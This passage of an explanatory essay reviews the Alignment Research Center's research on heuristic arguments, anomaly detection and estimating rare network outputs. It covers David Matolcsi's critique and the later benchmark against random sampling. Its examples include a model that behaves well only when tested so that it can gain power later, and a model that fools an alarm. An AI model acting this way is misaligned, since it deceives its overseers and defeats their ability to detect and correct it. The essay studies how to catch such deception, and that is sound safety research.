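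The plan also required a definition of "explanation". Nobody can prove much about a large network, so ARC wanted something weaker than proof, which it called a heuristic argument. Mathematicians use such arguments informally. For example, roughly one in ln *n* of the numbers near a large number *n* is prime. If one treats the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 as independent, this suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although such a crude argument doesn't prove it. ARC hoped to find a formal language for heuristic arguments, then a way to use the arguments to detect anomalies, and finally a way to find the arguments automatically. It thought there was a good chance the last step would be impossible by any method.

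By the end of 2022, ARC had found neither a solution nor a test case that defeats every strategy. It had chosen one approach and identified the main obstacles to it. It is hard to say whether this fulfilled the forecast, because Christiano and colleagues hadn't specified what would count as significant progress.

### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

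ARC's plan assumed that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. Matolcsi challenged this with the Hadamard conjecture, a simple claim about grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues couldn't find any simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to say that either the conjecture is false or everyone had missed the explanation.

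He worried more about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains it further. A program that looks for explanations has to accept some facts like this without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a plain fact about the data, it will miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

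Demanding deeper explanations can also divert effort from finding deception. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program that gets credit for good explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and never reach the deception. Matolcsi saw no plan for directing the program's effort to the right questions. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

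A colleague replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the rest of the plan changed. Matolcsi answered that researchers would still have to deal with facts learned from data. After thinking about it, the colleague agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid dealing with such facts.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply. ARC had once expected to treat some facts about chess, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to learn from data only facts about the outside world. The explanation also no longer has to cover every detail. It describes the structure that training put into the network, and the program works out smaller details when a question depends on them. The researcher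 admitted that this makes the plan more ambitious, but it also means that ARC can't blame the data if it fails to explain how a network plays chess.

Matolcsi's critique therefore seems to have identified real gaps. ARC's answers to some of them are now much more specific, but they are still theoretical, and nobody has yet explained a large trained network in this way.

### A benchmark for explanations

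Before the 2026 reply, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had adopted a stricter test. In 2025 it reorganised its work around beating random sampling at predicting what a network will do. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC explains that it made this change because its earlier work had no particular benchmark for judging progress or deciding when a method was good enough.

The new goal also has a direct use in safety. If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. If they knew the three conditions, they could estimate each probability with about three million runs and multiply the results.

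The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an explanation of a network's structure always allows a prediction at least as good as sampling, for the same amount of computation. If *μ* is the network's true average output, *σ*² the variance of its outputs and *G* the estimate, then with enough time for 1/*ε*² runs the estimate should satisfy

E[(*G* − *μ*)²] ≤ *ε*²*σ*².

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of ordinary sampling. The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define exactly. Roughly, it can't depend on assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Consider a network that takes *n* bits, where a simple argument predicts an average output of 0. If someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate is only 100/2*ⁿ*, because no one has yet found a reason in the network's structure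 to expect 1 elsewhere. This strictness is useful against a model that behaves well on every input its developers try.

ARC found a counterexample to its first version of the principle. The explanation could contain the correct average without explaining it, and the estimator could copy that number. The repaired version requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

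Some results can be compared with this standard. ARC's algorithm beats sampling at estimating the average output of certain networks with random weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, also reports that methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. Estimation is much harder for networks that reuse the same weights at every step, and in 2025 ARC had only partial results for a network with one trained layer.

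A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it contains neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. The results support the idea that explanations can replace sampling, but they provide little evidence about getting honest answers. Even a perfect estimate of how often an alarm will go off doesn't help if the model can fool the alarm. ARC has a separate plan for that problem.

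### Signs that broken proposals are helping

If broken proposals help, the benefit should be visible in later research, for example when researchers use an old counterexample to test a new design. In the ELK contest, the judges used a scrambled human simulator to defeat proposals that searched the reporter for a model of people. In 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), giving a personal view, raised the same threat against ARC's own plan. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

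ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears. Whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation should gain it too, so the model can't base a secret plan on knowledge the estimator lacks. Here an old failure clearly changed a new design. Watching the training also creates a practical problem that Matolcsi had pointed out. A company that keeps retraining an old base model can't go back and watch its original training, and might have to start from scratch.

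New proposals should also address the failures of earlier ones. The idea of asking why answers are consistent came from the weakness of checking only for consistency, and the repaired matching sampling principle removed a specific loophole. Anomaly detection is a worse example because it never became precise enough to refute, so it left no counterexample that a later proposal could avoid. The 2026 account describes it as mostly on the back burner, and its author can't say how it would work.

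It is also a good sign when researchers change direction for a reason that outsiders can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in 2025 that it had lacked a benchmark, and it has since launched a public contest to improve on its estimation algorithms for random networks. It also links to Matolcsi's critique from its website. A group that only wanted to protect its plan would have little reason to do either.

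A group can give good reasons for every change and still drift from its original question. ARC began with a superhuman predictor that might give false answers about whether a diamond had been stolen, and its best results are on untrained networks. Each step between them makes sense, but the results help with the original problem only if researchers can extend them to trained networks, and they don't yet know whether they can.

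Christiano left ARC, worked on AI safety for the US government, and returned in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he calls the research an ambitious bet and says he is excited about its chances. According to the summary of Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution. These odds can't be compared directly with his 50% estimate from 2021, which was about whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

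According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's learned structure and use it to improve an estimate. The account says that good examples in simple models would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag" for the plan.
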